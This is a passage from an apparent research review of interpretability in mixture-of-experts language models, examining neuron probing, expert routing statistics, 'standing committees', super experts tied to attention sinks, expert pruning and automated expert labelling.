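This is 0.67 when $p$ is 0.5, but 0.95 when $p$ is 0.9. An expert whose sample is 90% verbs would therefore score at least 0.95 on verbs at every $k$, even if none of its neurons distinguished verbs from nouns. Herbst and colleagues would interpret the resulting flat, high curve as evidence of monosemantic neurons. Choosing the expert with the best F1 score also favours experts with imbalanced samples, and the paper does not report the balance after filtering. Gurnee and colleagues checked their own results with a balanced measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, and found little difference, but no router had filtered their data.

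### A larger pool of candidates

OLMoE-1B-7B has 16 layers of 64 experts with 1,024 neurons each, or 1,048,576 in total. OLMo-7B has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, or 352,256 in total. OLMoE has about three times as many neurons because its residual stream is narrower, so each neuron needs fewer weights. The comparison with OLMo-7B therefore matches total parameters but not the number of neurons.

The imbalance is larger at $k = 1$, because the method picks one neuron from each dense layer but one from every expert in a mixture-of-experts layer. The table below follows from the configurations Herbst and colleagues list. Its last column assumes that the router spreads tokens evenly across experts.

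| Model | Routing sparsity | Neurons | Single-neuron probes per concept | Test tokens per probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 352,256 | 32 | 1,250 |
| Qwen3-4B | dense | 350,208 | 36 | 1,250 |
| pythia-12b | dense | 737,280 | 36 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 3,670,016 | 256 | about 310 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | about 160 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0625 | 4,718,592 | 6,144 | about 80 |

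More probes mean more chances to find a good neuron in the MoE, which matters because the mean-difference rule can select a poor one. It ranks a neuron that averages 10 on verbs and 8 on other tokens, with wide variation around both, above one that averages 1 on verbs and almost exactly 0 elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues used the rule as a first filter before slower searches for the best set. Herbst and colleagues used it alone, so some of the dense models' low scores at $k = 1$ may reflect a poor choice of neuron.

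Having more probes also makes the MoE's best score more likely to be high by chance. The paper describes a training set and a test set but no validation set, so the best layer or expert appears to have been chosen using the same test scores that the paper reports. Gurnee and colleagues also reported the best layer by its test score, but a dense model has only a few dozen layers to choose from.

Suppose each model has 20 equally good probes with a true accuracy of 90 percent and independent errors. By luck alone, the best of the 20 would score about 92 percent in a dense model, 93 in Mixtral, 94 in OLMoE and 96 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Scores would rise with routing sparsity even though the models' neurons were equally clean. In practice, the effect of luck could be smaller, because an expert that specializes in a concept probably receives more than an even share of the sample. Choosing the expert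 on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would remove this bias.

There is some evidence that the number of neurons does not fully explain the MoEs' lead. Gurnee and colleagues compared dense models with between about 12,000 and 524,000 neurons. Larger models had cleaner neurons for some concepts, such as programming languages, but neurons for parts of speech hardly changed, and the smallest models had the cleanest neurons for some of the simplest text properties. With more neurons, a model can also split a concept into finer ones, which lowers the single-neuron score. Parts of speech and surface properties make up 26 of Herbst and colleagues' 58 concepts, and the MoEs were ahead on those too. This result does not rule out an effect of lucky choices or class balance.

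### Differences in training

Only the OLMo and Qwen3 families have both mixture-of-experts and dense models in the comparison, and even within these families the training differs. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) gives about 5 trillion training tokens for OLMoE-1B-7B and 2.5 trillion for OLMo-7B. The other pairs compare models from different developers, which can also differ in design. Pythia-12b, for example, uses an older feed-forward design without a gate.

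The trend with routing sparsity depends heavily on Mixtral, the only model at 0.25. Mixtral also has by far the widest experts, with 14,336 neurons each, compared with 768 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and it is the only model that Herbst and colleagues loaded in eight-bit precision. Any of these differences could contribute to its lower scores. Expert width was also a confound in the toy experiments.

### Other evidence about neurons

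Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) provide partial support from a different test in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They probed for 1,500 two-word phrases and found that single neurons detected them with a mean AUC of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But in dense models, the text that activated each chosen neuron most strongly contained the target phrase in close to 0 percent of cases, compared with 75.6 percent for features from transcoders, which are auxiliary networks, related to SAEs, that imitate a feed-forward layer using a few active features at a time.

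For neurons in Gemma 4 26B A4B, an MoE from Google, the figure was 20.1 percent. This is probably better evidence for cleaner MoE neurons than the probing scores, because it checks each neuron on ordinary text. About four in five phrases still had no matching neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that MoEs do better because they have many more neurons, but did not test whether routing also helps. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* starts from a similar idea, that wide networks with sparse activations are more likely to capture interpretable factors.

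Current MoEs have both routing and more neurons, so which of the two is the cause hardly matters for determining whether their neurons are cleaner. The cause does matter for predictions about future models, because a developer could make routing sparser by running fewer of the same experts, without adding any neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that dense neurons are easier to interpret than is usually thought. Neurons in Gemma 3 4B were about as coherent as transcoder features when judged by their strongest activations. They became noticeably less coherent when the sample covered their whole range of activation, so the same neuron can look monosemantic or polysemantic depending on which activations a researcher examines.

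Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured which neurons matter for broad domains such as medicine and mathematics. They scored each neuron in six MoEs by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weight, and took the top 6.25 percent in each layer. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 percent. About 6 percent would be shared by chance.

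The overlap within a domain was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than expected from the choice of experts alone, so different subjects draw on different neurons inside the same expert. On average, only 28 to 40 percent of a domain's top neurons were unique to it, although some of the nine domains differed only in task format. Zhou and colleagues did not study dense models, whose neurons may divide up in much the same way.

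*Deconstructing Pre-training*, which uses the same OLMoE and OLMo-7B pair, reports the result that fits least well with localized computation. Removing the most important 1 percent of feed-forward neurons reduced a measure of factual recall by about 35 percent in OLMoE and about 96 percent in OLMo-7B. OLMoE kept far more of its recall even though it lost three times as many neurons (roughly 10,500, compared with 3,500 in OLMo-7B). This suggests that OLMoE spreads factual knowledge more widely, even if its individual neurons detect grammatical or formatting concepts more cleanly. The difference in training data also affects this comparison.

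Small models trained for the purpose could remove that difference. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a dense model and an MoE on the same text, but they compared crosscoder features instead of neurons. Some of the features they counted as shared pointed in opposite directions in the two models, so the actual overlap may be smaller than their count.

*Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale* (2026) has more complete controls. It uses the same dataset and training recipe for an MoE with 21.06 million total parameters (14.77 million active) and two dense models, one matched to the active count and the other to the total. Probing three such models would show much more clearly whether routing itself makes neurons cleaner, if researchers used separate tokens to choose the best expert and applied the same filtering to the dense neurons.

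## Which experts are chosen, and what happens when they are removed

Recording which experts the router selects on different kinds of text takes less work than probing inside the experts, because it only requires running the model. Researchers have done this for many open MoE models. Some found experts that clearly favour one subject, and others found almost none. The studies examined different models, but they also counted different quantities and counted them at different tokens.

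### Counting experts by subject

In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), the paper released with its model, Mistral AI published an early count of how often each expert is chosen. Its researchers ran Mixtral-8x7B on several parts of the Pile, a large text collection organized by source, and recorded the share of tokens sent to each of the eight experts in the first, a middle and the last layer. They were surprised to find no obvious pattern by topic. The shares were very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers in all three layers. Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems had a slightly different distribution.

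Routing followed syntax more closely. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. Consecutive tokens also had the same first-choice expert more often than the 12.5 percent expected by chance. The rate was 24 to 28 percent in the middle layer, but only 14 to 15 percent in the first layer.

OLMoE's developers reached a different verdict about their own model in *OLMoE* (2024). They defined an expert's specialization in a domain as

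$$\text{specialization}(E_i, D) = \frac{N_{E_i,D}}{N_D}$$

where $N_D$ is the number of tokens from domain $D$ and $N_{E_i,D}$ is the number of those tokens for which the router selected expert $i$. With 8 of 64 experts active, chance is 12.5 percent. Many experts were far above or below that on distinctive kinds of text, and one expert in the first layer processed nearly 100 percent of arXiv tokens. On a general web crawl, the load was much more even.

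The developers also applied this measure to Mixtral and found that it used its experts nearly uniformly, as Mistral had. The two studies therefore disagree mainly because the models differ. The developers suspect that Mistral "upcycled" Mixtral, starting every expert as a copy of a dense model's feed-forward network. Experts that begin as copies may stay too similar to specialize.

Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, found support for this in the weights. Mixtral's experts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.3 with each other, and a similarity of about 0.6 with the feed-forward network of the dense Mistral 7B. In DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, both trained from scratch, the similarity between experts was close to zero. Two experts could contain the same neurons in a different order, so Lo and colleagues also rearranged the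 neurons to find the best match. The similarity in DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1 was still only about 0.01.

Experts with different weights can still compute similar functions. When Lo and colleagues ran every expert, including those the router had not selected, on the same short text, Grok-1's experts gave very similar outputs. They suggest that each Grok-1 expert is large enough to learn a bit of everything, and they think it is too early to conclude that MoE experts are truly different from one another.

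Experts in newer models with many small experts do show some preference by domain. Zhou and colleagues identified the experts that held a disproportionate share of one domain's most important neurons, then counted how often new text was routed to them. As a group, these experts received a larger share of the routing on text from their own domain than on text from other domains. The difference ranged from 4 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE to 26 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

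### Subjects, words and languages

The OLMoE measure gives the share of a subject's tokens that go to an expert, which can be very different from the share of the expert's tokens that come from that subject. Suppose arXiv papers are 1 percent of all text and the load is even, so each expert processes 12.5 percent of tokens. Even if one expert receives every arXiv token, those tokens are only 8 percent of what it processes. This expert would be useful to a researcher looking for where the model processes scientific papers, but the label "arXiv expert" would mislead a researcher who wants to know what the expert does.

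Lasy and colleagues found that experts received tokens from each subset of the Pile roughly in proportion to that subset's share of the corpus. This fits their view that an expert handles a collection of unrelated narrow features.

Counts by individual token show much stronger patterns than counts by subject. OLMoE's developers calculated how often each token in the vocabulary went to a given expert as the router's first choice. In layer 7, one expert received "Jesus" 98 percent of the time and "Holy" 80 percent. Another received most place names from the Middle East, along with "Singapore". A third received the names of weekdays, but also "Olympic" and "rugby". These patterns look more like specialized roles than the subject counts do, though some of the percentages may rest on few occurrences because the developers included any token that appeared at least ten times.

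Routing in the later layers depended more on the token the model was about to produce than on the one it had just read, so a researcher who looks only at the input text will miss part of what determines routing.

*OpenMoE* (2024) reports a similar contrast between tokens and subjects. Its experts showed no significant specialization in programming languages, even rare ones such as Assembly, but relatively clear specialization in natural languages. Some individual tokens went to the same few experts regardless of context. Routing by token may explain all of these findings. Russian and Hindi share almost no tokens, so a router that sorted purely by token would produce experts that prefer one language or the other. The same router would mix Java and Python, which share many keywords and symbols. In OLMoE, the most specialized expert in layer 7 handled Cyrillic and Devanagari letters, which could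 count as a preference for certain languages or for certain characters.

Routers also settle early in training, when a model probably knows little beyond words and simple syntax. After 1 percent of pretraining, up to about 60 percent of OLMoE's expert choices already matched those of the finished model. The experts keep changing for much longer. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by importance at successive checkpoints of three model families. These neuron rankings kept changing during pretraining, with median correlations between neighbouring checkpoints of 0.84 to 0.94, even where the ranking of whole experts looked stable. During post-training the correlations were above 0.99. Routing can therefore stay much the same while the computation inside the experts changes.

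### The same word in two senses

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, tested whether routing depends on more than the token by using about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. In some pairs the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and in others its meaning differs. They asked each model to define the word in context and counted how many experts the two sentences had in common at each layer.

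Chance overlap depends on the design of the model. If a layer selects $k$ of $N$ experts at random for each sentence, the expected number in common is $k^2/N$, or 0.5 for Mixtral-8x7B and 0.25 for DeepSeek-R1. Olson and colleagues corrected for this with

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected}}$$

so that 0 means chance and 1 means identical experts. Overlap was higher when the word kept its meaning, in DeepSeek-R1 and in both Mixtral models they tested. The difference was statistically significant in all three and largest in DeepSeek-R1, especially in the intermediate layers.

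Mixtral's router therefore does respond to meaning, even though its choices did not vary by topic in Mistral's own count. The two results are compatible because small differences between paired sentences can disappear when researchers average over millions of tokens from a whole subject. Zhou and colleagues also found that neurons important for one domain differed from those important for another even when they compared only tokens that all the domains shared, so the difference did not come from the tokens alone.

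However, a router can respond to meaning even if no expert has a meaningful function. Because the router is linear, tokens with similar vectors tend to get the same experts. If the residual stream represents the two senses of "bank" differently, routing will usually differ too, whatever the experts compute. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) similarly argues that routing reflects geometry and not necessarily expertise. Two sentences that use a word in the same sense are also more likely to be about similar things, which may account for some of the overlap in their routing.

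Olson and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1 may show a stronger effect because it has more experts. Their second experiment is less convincing. They trained an SAE on 200,000 tokens of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in a science game and reported that tokens with the same SAE feature, such as one active on "hypothesis", went to a consistent set of experts. But experts 15 and 89 were among the five most frequent for every token listed under "hypothesis", "approach", "consider" and "so". That layer may send many tokens to these two experts regardless of the feature.

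### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that the important experts are mostly the same for every subject. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains, including mathematics, physics, humanities and law. They then ran three models on the questions and calculated an expert contribution index for each expert $i$, domain $\tau$ and layer $\ell$:

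$$c_{i,\tau}^{(\ell)} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_\tau}\big[G^{(\ell)}(x)_i\big]$$

Here $G^{(\ell)}(x)_i$ is the weight the router gives to expert $i$ on question $x$, so the index is the expert's average weight in that domain. An expert selected with large weights therefore scores higher than one selected equally often with small weights, whereas a count of selections would score them the same.

For each domain, Wang and colleagues took the $k$ experts with the highest index, where $k$ is the number the model normally runs. They compared domains using Jaccard similarity, the number of experts two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was about 0.87 in all three models. For sets of eight, two domains therefore shared more than seven experts on average. Randomly chosen sets would share an average of about one expert in OLMoE and 0.5 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

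The standing committee is a smaller group within these sets. To be a candidate, an expert must be among the top $k$ in more than 80 percent of domains. Wang and colleagues then ranked the candidates within each domain and kept those that no other candidate beat on both average rank and stability of rank. In the layers they highlight, committees had two to five members and received up to 70.5 percent of the routing weight. Across all layers, some committees had only one member, and the share was as low as 14 percent.

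These figures overstate how concentrated routing is. If a router always chose the same $k$ experts and weighted them equally, four of six chosen experts would already receive 66.7 percent of the routing weight. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that Wang and colleagues also report, would be $1 - k/N$.

| Model | Active experts | Mean Jaccard overlap | Largest committee share | Share with equal weights | Gini reported | Gini with equal weights |
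|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.867 | 70.5% (4 experts) | 66.7% | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.867 | 67.0% (5 experts) | 62.5% | 0.947 | 0.938 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 0.874 | 44.0% (3 experts) | 37.5% | 0.896 | 0.875 |

The reported values are only slightly above what equal weights would produce. Wang and colleagues say they used the router's full distribution, which would normally put some weight on experts outside the top $k$. The totals leave almost no room for that weight, so either their calculation dropped it or there was very little of it. They also interpret Qwen3's higher Gini coefficient as a sign that larger expert pools make routing more centralized, but the coefficient would rise anyway when a model runs 8 of 128 experts instead of 8 of 64.

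Committees are also small partly because of the selection rule. If seven candidates had random ranks and stability, the rule would keep about 2.6 of them on average. The main evidence for a standing committee is therefore the overlap between domains, and the relevant group is closer to the whole top $k$ than to two or three leading experts.

### How much the question format could explain

Wang and colleagues measured routing at the last token of each question unless they specified otherwise. Multiple-choice prompts often end in the same words, such as "Answer:", whatever the subject. If theirs did, they were largely comparing the same token across domains. The next token also varies little between subjects, since it should be one of four letters. OLMoE's later layers route largely by the upcoming token, so they would probably select the same experts for every subject at that point, even if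 they separated the subjects clearly while processing the question.

To address this concern, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 samples of web text in ten languages, sorted into four language groups. They again found small committees, which received 12 to 66 percent of the routing weight, and concluded that the phenomenon does not depend on the exam format.

Most of the members changed, however. Across the 14 layers listed for web text, the committees have 28 members in total, and 8 of these also belong to the exam committee at the same layer, compared with about one expected by chance. A few experts thus seem to be important for very different inputs, but most of the committee depends on the input. The samples differed from the exam in both language and format, so the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed.

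Zhou and colleagues separated format from content more directly by comparing multiple-choice and free-generation inputs within the same category, such as medicine. The sets of most important neurons overlapped by about 35 percent between the two formats, compared with 61 to 67 percent between samples in the same format. Changing the format alone can therefore alter much of the computation.

Zhou and colleagues also found that, of their six models, Qwen3-30B-A3B had the strongest domain preferences, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it used nearly the same experts for every domain. The results probably differ in large part because Zhou and colleagues counted expert choices over whole texts, while Wang and colleagues counted them mostly at the last token. Recording the router's choices at every token of the exam questions would be a simple way to check this.

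A case study in Wang and colleagues' paper gives similar evidence. Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" regularly went to committee members in several domains, while technical terms went to many different experts depending on context. Wang and colleagues conclude that a core of experts handles reasoning and grammar and a periphery handles specialist knowledge. The claim about grammar fits the earlier token counts. The claim about reasoning is less clear, because an expert selected for "suppose" and question marks could simply process those tokens rather than control reasoning.

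### Necessary and dedicated

Researchers test whether a model depends on an expert by removing it and measuring which behaviours get worse. Routing counts cannot show this because they only record how often the expert is chosen. An expert is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour gets much worse without it. It is dedicated to the behaviour if, in addition, other behaviours stay roughly the same. For example, a computer's power supply is necessary for playing music but not dedicated to it, because the computer's other functions also need power.

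Testing for dedication takes more work than testing for necessity, because the researcher also has to measure behaviours that should not change. For example, a researcher studying experts that favour Hindi would need to remove them and then test the model on Hindi and several other languages. The opposite error is also possible, because an expert might be dedicated to a task but not necessary for it if another expert can take over when it is removed.

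*DeepSeekMoE* (2024) uses "specialization" to mean that experts are hard to replace, not that they are dedicated to particular subjects. DeepSeek's researchers blocked the experts the router scored highest for each token and had it choose from the rest. Prediction error rose faster in their model than in an older MoE design that had the same error before the intervention. They conclude that their routed experts are harder to replace than the older design's. This is evidence that the experts have learned different things, but it does not show what any of them has learned.

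The same researchers disabled the model's one shared expert and ran an extra routed expert in its place to keep the amount of computation the same. The loss on the Pile rose from 1.808 to 2.414. If they measured loss in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token fell by about 45 percent. The shared expert runs on every token, so it is necessary for nearly everything the model does, and it is designed not to specialize in any particular kind of token.

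### Masking the committee

Wang and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-V2-Lite needs its committees. They set the routing weights of one layer's committee to zero, rescaled the remaining weights and scored the model on MMLU.

| Masked layer | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

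The drop is very large for such a small intervention, since the committee listed for layer 10 has only one member. But masking probably damaged the model's ability to produce an answer in the expected form, rather than its knowledge. With layer 26 masked, only about 5 percent of the answers it gave were correct, while guessing among four options would get 25 percent right. One might expect such damage from removing the experts the model uses most at the point where the answer begins.

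Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare this with masking random experts or other experts that the router uses equally often. The second comparison matters more because committee members are by definition among the most heavily weighted experts, so removing them removes much of the layer's output. Some layers contain a natural control. In layer 11, for example, an expert outside the committee had nearly as high an average contribution as the members. If masking that expert caused the same damage, the committee would not be special.

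### Super experts

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, did include random controls. They looked for experts in the early layers whose outputs contain extreme values, defined as above the 99.5th percentile for all experts and more than a tenth of the largest value in the model. Very few experts qualified. The researchers skipped these super experts whenever the router selected them, and compared the result with skipping the same number of random experts in the same layers.

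| Model | Super experts | Average score, intact | Without super experts | Without random experts, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning off | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning on | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

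The two reasoning models were tested on harder problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, so their scores cannot be compared with those of the other models. Without its super experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B repeated itself on nearly every mathematics problem until it reached the length limit.

These experts have an identifiable function that is unrelated to subject matter. In many transformers, attention heads put most of their attention on the first token, even when it carries little information. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one, and the sink seems to provide a harmless place for that weight when the head has nothing useful to retrieve. Su and colleagues traced how the sink arises in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The router gives the super experts, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3, very high scores on the first token. These experts gradually build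 up extreme values in that token's residual stream, and the later layers treat the token as a sink. Removing the three experts reduced attention to the first token by roughly 90 percent.

The same experts qualified as super experts on web text, Chinese exam questions, mathematics and code, and post-training did not change the set. By the definitions above, super experts are necessary for almost every task but not dedicated to any. Mechanistically, though, they are among the clearest examples of localized computation in an MoE model.

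Removing the super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B with reasoning off cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 89.6 to 42.4. Its score on easy science questions fell only from 79.5 to 76.1. The mathematics score probably fell further because an error at any step can spoil a long calculation. Someone who ran only these two tests could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that the super experts specialize in mathematics.

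Super experts also mostly fall outside the standing committees. None of Qwen3's three super experts appears in the committees that Wang and colleagues list for its first four layers. Super experts act mainly on the first token, so a measurement at the last token would miss them. An expert can therefore have little weight in a routing average and still be essential.

Su and colleagues ran controls on DeepSeek-V2-Lite that partly fill the gap in the masking test. Skipping two random experts left the model's MMLU score at about 55 percent, so masking a committee probably does more damage than removing just any expert. But skipping both super experts lowered the score only to 42 percent, a much smaller fall than Wang and colleagues report for a single committee expert in the same model. Different scoring methods may explain this. Wang and colleagues counted missing answers, while the evaluation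 tool that Su and colleagues used normally compares the probabilities of the four options, so a model that can no longer format an answer may still score well.

In some models, refusals of harmful requests may also depend on a few experts, although *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports few apparent safety experts in Mixtral.

### Pruning whole experts

Developers remove experts mainly to save memory. *REAP the Experts* (2025) introduces a method for removing the experts that contribute least to their layer's output. The alternative, merging similar experts, causes an irreversible error because the router can no longer control them separately. The pruned models kept high accuracy on a wide range of generation tasks. The researchers hope such methods will help people deploy models for particular domains on limited hardware.

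Successful pruning shows that a model can do without certain experts on the tasks tested, but those experts may still have a function in other tasks. An expert for Devanagari script, for example, would contribute almost nothing to English text, so a method that measured contributions on English would remove it, and English benchmarks would not reveal the loss. Such pruning is useful to a developer who only needs English. For interpretability, the size of the loss in Hindi would be more informative. If it were large and other languages were unaffected, the expert would be both necessary for Hindi and dedicated to it.

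Pruning can also test whether the expert is the right unit. Zhou and colleagues removed individual neurons from all the experts, keeping those important for at least some domains. With 75 percent of neurons left, six models retained 91 to 98 percent of their performance on average. On GLM-4.7-Flash, this method scored 2.9 percentage points higher than REAP over eleven tasks. Since different domains use different neurons in the same expert, removing a whole expert probably discards some neurons that a domain needs.

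## Can an expert be described in a sentence?

Counting the tokens routed to an expert, or removing the expert, can show that it matters, but neither method describes what it does. Two groups have had language models write descriptions of experts and then tested those descriptions. Herbst and colleagues concluded that most experts have one narrow task, which a short label can capture. Lasy and colleagues studied one of the same models, OLMoE-1B-7B, but concluded that experts typically handle a mixture of unrelated things.

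### Labels from the strongest examples

Herbst and colleagues first had to decide which text best shows an expert at work. They argue that the router's weight is a poor guide, because a selected expert can still output a vector close to zero. They instead measured how far the expert moves the residual stream, and scored each snippet $s$ by its strongest token:

$$\text{score}(s, E_i) = \max_{x \in s} g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert_2$$

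They ran the models on 2 million tokens from the Pile, in snippets of 32 tokens, and kept the 40 highest-scoring snippets for each expert. A language model, the explainer, read 20 of these snippets and the tokens that the expert promoted most at its peaks, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. The same language model, with different instructions, served as the scorer. It read the label and 20 new snippets, ten from the same expert's top 40 and ten from other experts in the layer, and judged which ones fitted the label.

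Herbst and colleagues labelled nearly 1,100 experts in OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and sorted the labels into four roles. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. Qwen3, which has the sparsest routing of the three, had the highest average score.

| Role | Example | What the expert seems to do |
|---|---|---|
| Morphological | OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Continues chemical and biological words with endings such as "-amine" |
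| Syntactic | ERNIE, layer 15, expert 0 | Promotes likely continuations after "and" or "or" |
| Semantic | OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Promotes legal and patent terms such as "inventor" |
| Operational | OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Closes braces in LaTeX |

Some experts looked even narrower, such as one in Qwen3 that responded to the provinces and districts of Iran and one in OLMoE that responded to the rules of role-playing games. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts carry out fine-grained tasks, rather than covering broad subjects or simply processing particular tokens.

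They also looked for evidence that did not depend on the labels. They grouped OLMoE's output vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters of similar tokens and measured how far the tokens each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. They argue that an expert on a broad subject would already stand out with 10 clusters.

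This is evidence against broad subjects, but it is weaker evidence that each expert has a single task. Finer clusters will nearly always give a higher score, because splitting a cluster can reveal new differences without hiding old ones. An expert with several unrelated narrow tasks would also have the same profile. If it promoted closing brackets, words about bees and names of graphics software, its output would fall in several of the ten broad clusters but in only a handful of the 5,000.

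### Triggers and targets

A label can fit the text where an expert runs without describing the expert's effect on the output. To check for this, Herbst and colleagues picked ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers and had a language model write 20 test cases for each expert from its label alone. Each case has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room".

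They then ranked the experts in the layer by direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each expert's output vector adds to the model's score for the target word. In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or elsewhere in the top eight. In 80 percent of cases where the sentence was written for another expert, the router did not select the labelled expert.

Being in the top eight is easy because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any expert that the router selects and that favours the target at all will qualify. The 80 percent figure is also unremarkable, since with an even load the router would skip any given expert on 87.5 percent of tokens. More usefully, someone who knows only the label can usually write a new sentence that activates the intended expert, which shows that the label has predictive value.

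Herbst and colleagues describe this evidence as causal, but they did not remove or alter any expert, and direct attribution leaves out effects that pass through later layers. The test also checks only what the label describes, so an expert with ten functions would pass if its label described one of them correctly.

### Why an expert might mix unrelated topics

Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert must handle many narrow topics and patterns, which they call micro-domains, because text contains far more of them than a layer has experts. Anatomy and medical procedures, for example, are micro-domains within medicine. Under the domain specialization hypothesis, an expert's micro-domains are similar and form one coherent domain. Under the superposed specialization hypothesis, they are largely unrelated, like the concepts that activate a polysemantic neuron.

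They give two arguments for expecting an expert to handle a mixture of unrelated micro-domains. The first is interference, as in the toy models. If an expert handled two micro-domains that are often active on the same token, they would compete for its neurons. Spices and C preprocessor directives almost never occur together, so one expert can store a separate computation for each with little interference. The argument leaves out a benefit of grouping similar material in one expert, which can then reuse the same neurons for inputs that need the same processing.

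The second argument concerns load balancing. A document usually stays on one subject, so a small batch of text covers few subjects. If the training loss requires an even load within each batch, the router has to spread the tokens of one subject across all the experts.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, tested almost exactly this. They point out that large training runs divide each batch among many processors, and that most open-source frameworks calculate the balancing loss separately on each portion. They trained models of up to 43 billion parameters with the loss calculated either per portion or over a much larger part of the batch. Balancing each portion produced experts that ran at similar rates on code, mathematics and literature, and no expert received more than 15 percent of the tokens from any of the three. Balancing over the larger part produced many experts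 that received more than 20 percent of the mathematics tokens.

The models balanced over the larger batches also predicted text slightly better. As a control, Qiu and colleagues balanced over a random sample of the whole batch that was the size of one portion, and the models kept nearly all of this improvement. The variety of the text therefore mattered more than the number of tokens.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* explains this mathematically, proving that under a simplified balancing loss, the router learns to ignore any direction that all the tokens share. In a small portion of text on one subject, the subject is probably such a direction. The paper also reports signs of this suppression in gpt-oss-20b, but not in two models that balance the load without an extra loss. How mixed an expert becomes therefore depends partly on a training choice that developers could easily change.

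### Counting the topics

To compare the two hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues used SAE features to represent micro-domains. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it. A language model described each feature, and the researchers grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

If an expert had a single domain, all 20 features should fall into one cluster. If they fell at random into 50 equally large clusters, the expected number of occupied clusters would be

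$$50 \times \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

The average was 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. Experts are therefore more coherent than a random mixture, but still closer to a random mixture than to a single domain.

Parts of the method may raise the cluster count. Expecting an expert's features to fall into one cluster is strict, since a medical expert's features for drugs, anatomy and hospital records could easily fall into three. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to at most one expert. If several experts share a domain, this rule splits the domain's features among them, so each expert's 20 features may include less related ones. However, real clusters vary in size, which lowers the count expected by chance, so the experts may be closer to random than the comparison with 16.6 suggests.

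Lasy and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to predict routing from SAE features. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the F1 score was 0.19 when the classifier could use one active feature per token and 0.73 when it could use 128. They take this as further evidence of mixed experts. The result shows that routing depends on many features at once, but those features could describe different aspects of one domain.

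### How RouterInterp writes a description

Lasy and colleagues built their labelling method, RouterInterp, on the assumption that an expert may need several descriptions. It starts by finding the features that cause the router to choose the expert. Let $h_i(x)$ be the router's score for expert $i$, and let $\tau_i(x)$ be the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The expert runs if its margin is positive:

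$$m_i(x) = h_i(x) - \tau_i(x)$$

If feature $f$ has activation $z_f$ and direction $d_f$, its contribution to the margin is approximately

$$c_{if}(x) = z_f\, d_f^{\top} \nabla_x m_i(x)$$

This estimates how far the margin would fall if the feature were absent. For example, gpt-oss-20b runs four experts per token. If an expert scores 2.1 and the fourth-best of its rivals scores 1.8, the margin is 0.3. A feature that contributes 0.5 is decisive, because without it the margin would be about −0.2 and the expert would not run.

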